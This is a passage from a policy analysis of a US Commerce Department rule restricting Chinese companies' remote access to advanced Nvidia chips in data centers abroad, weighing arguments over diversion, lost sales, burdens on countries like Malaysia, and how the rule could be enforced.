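Supporters argue that Chinese companies can train the same models on rented chips as on imported ones. ByteDance, for example, could train a model on B200s in Malaysia, copy it onto a hard drive and take it to Beijing, so a ban on shipping B200s to China achieves little. BIS describes the rule as a way to bring the treatment of remote access closer to existing controls on physical shipments. Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said that America's best AI chips are "not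 for sale to our foremost enemy" and that the rule would help protect the US lead in AI (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

The evidence mostly supports this argument. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained Qwen and Doubao partly on rented chips in Southeast Asia, and the Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese AI companies get about a quarter of their computing abroad. China's limits on sending user data abroad make rented chips a slightly worse substitute, mainly for fine-tuning.

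Another argument for the rule is that the US government can influence what happens to a chip much more easily in Malaysia than in Shanghai. The owner in Malaysia needs American suppliers for its next shipment and spare parts, so it has a reason to obey US rules. An American owner is also subject to American courts, which helps explain why BIS exempts US companies from the license requirement for the five countries.

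Opponents can use the same fact to argue that, if Chinese companies are going to get American computing power at all, it is safer for them to rent it. A neocloud can cut off a Chinese customer within hours, but the US government cannot switch off an H200 that Nvidia has sold to a company in Beijing. BIS has partly accepted this argument for the newest chips, because it considers licenses to rent B200s to Chinese companies abroad while the same chips remain off limits in China.

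Supporters answer that cutting off a customer works only if someone notices a problem in time. Once a company has trained a model and copied it, the owner of the chips can't take it back. This is a good argument about training, but the power to switch off the chips is worth more when a company is using them to run a model day to day.

### Lost sales and influence

Nvidia's warning that limits on American chips help Chinese suppliers also applies to rentals, which involve large sums. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies' computing power abroad to grow in 2027 by the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s, or roughly 780,000 B200s. Those B200s would cost about $54 billion at the price of the Aolani hardware.

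Nvidia would not lose all of this, even if BIS refused every license. The 1.8 million is only about 8% of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia was expected to make in 2026, so other customers might buy much of it. The companies that rent out the chips have fewer alternatives. Aolani, for example, can't easily find another customer as large as ByteDance.

Wessner (2026) argues more broadly, in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, that export controls can delay China's technological progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. He wants targeted restrictions alongside steady investment in American innovation. The report was published in September, before the rule. A supporter of the rule could accept all of this and still want the delay, especially while AI is improving quickly. The two sides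 disagree about how much a year or two is worth and whether Chinese chipmakers would use the lost sales to catch up. Their shortage of advanced memory makes that unlikely in the next two years.

### The burden on other countries

The license requirement for five countries applies whether or not a company has Chinese customers, so Singtel needs licenses too. The requirement can slow even a project that Nvidia helped start, as lenders' questions about Zankore show.

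Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes BIS for not publishing evidence against each of the five countries. It also asks whether better enforcement of the old rules would have done more to stop diversion than new licenses will. BIS has some grounds for its choice of countries. Investigators have followed suspicious servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and Megaspeed had companies in Thailand, but there is much less public evidence against Brazil.

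One argument for the requirement is that BIS can still approve sales, and could do so quickly for ordinary buyers. Companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia got licenses for large orders in 2025, but only after long negotiations between governments, which a university or a small neocloud can't conduct. If BIS takes months to process routine applications, American companies will gain customers in these countries because they don't have to wait.

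Garcia Herrero also objects that the threshold for remote use is so low that it covers almost any AI data center. She is right from an operator's point of view, since five racks of B200s exceed it. Many operators with a mix of customers will therefore have to check every customer. The law firm Katten told clients that their main risk comes from who their customers are rather than where the data center is.

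### Is the rule too weak?

Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, reported two days after the announcement that some members of Congress were pushing to go further by adding several export control measures to the annual defense bill. Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step", which suggests he does not consider the work finished.

Someone who thinks the rule is too weak can point to several gaps. Chinese companies can still run advanced models for millions of users while staying below the threshold, and they can apparently rent chips inside the United States without a license. BIS can also approve large rentals case by case. Lowering the threshold would narrow the first gap but add to the burden that Garcia Herrero describes. The gap for US data centers is harder to defend, although American authorities can at least inspect those sites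 and subpoena their records.

The Trump administration issued the rule without Congress and could also suspend it in a trade deal, as it did with the Affiliates Rule. The Remote Access Security Act would not prevent this, because it would allow BIS to regulate remote access but not require it to. To prevent a suspension, Congress would have to write the restriction into law, which would make the threshold harder to adjust as chips get faster.

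### Who checks the customers

BIS now has to enforce a rule that other parts of the government wrote. Stan reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, had never seen this happen before. Treasury officials know how to trace companies' owners, which is useful here. But BIS staff will have to decide what counts as a linked data center or a recommendation system while handling license applications from five more countries.

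Inspections abroad take time. Malaysia alone had 55 approved data centers in operation in November 2026, so one inspector would have to visit about one a week to see each of them once a year. Not all of them have advanced chips, and BIS could inspect only the most suspicious ones. But it would also have to cover four other countries and sites like Nscale's in Norway.

An inspector visiting a data center can count the racks, compare serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records and work out the aggregate TPP in a day. These checks give good evidence of whether servers have been diverted, because missing servers leave empty space. To learn who is using the servers remotely, the inspector would also need contracts, payment records and login data, since the racks look the same whether ByteDance or a Malaysian bank is using them.

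BIS agents can't simply demand operators' documents abroad, and even their 2025 check on Megaspeed in Singapore was voluntary. Singapore's offer of help and Malaysia's records of data center tenants could show BIS where to look, but the agents would still need those documents.

BIS has tried to make up for this by giving companies a reason to disclose their owners. If a foreign data center will not or cannot provide ownership information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Faisal. A server maker that gets no answer from a buyer must treat the sale as if it needed a license, so a buyer that refuses to answer may not get the chips.

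This should work fairly well against companies with hidden shareholders. It is less useful against an operator like Datasection, which can be open about its own shareholders but sells through an intermediary whose owners may not be the people using the chips. Companies can also give false answers, and a server maker in Taiwan has few ways to check what a neocloud in Malaysia tells it.

Lenders may prove better at checking than BIS. A bank can refuse to release money until the borrower shows it the customer's contract, and can ask again every year. It could also lose money if BIS cuts the borrower off. But this works only while an operator needs to borrow. A Chinese customer that pays for the hardware in advance, as Apex appears to have done with Megaspeed, can bypass the banks.
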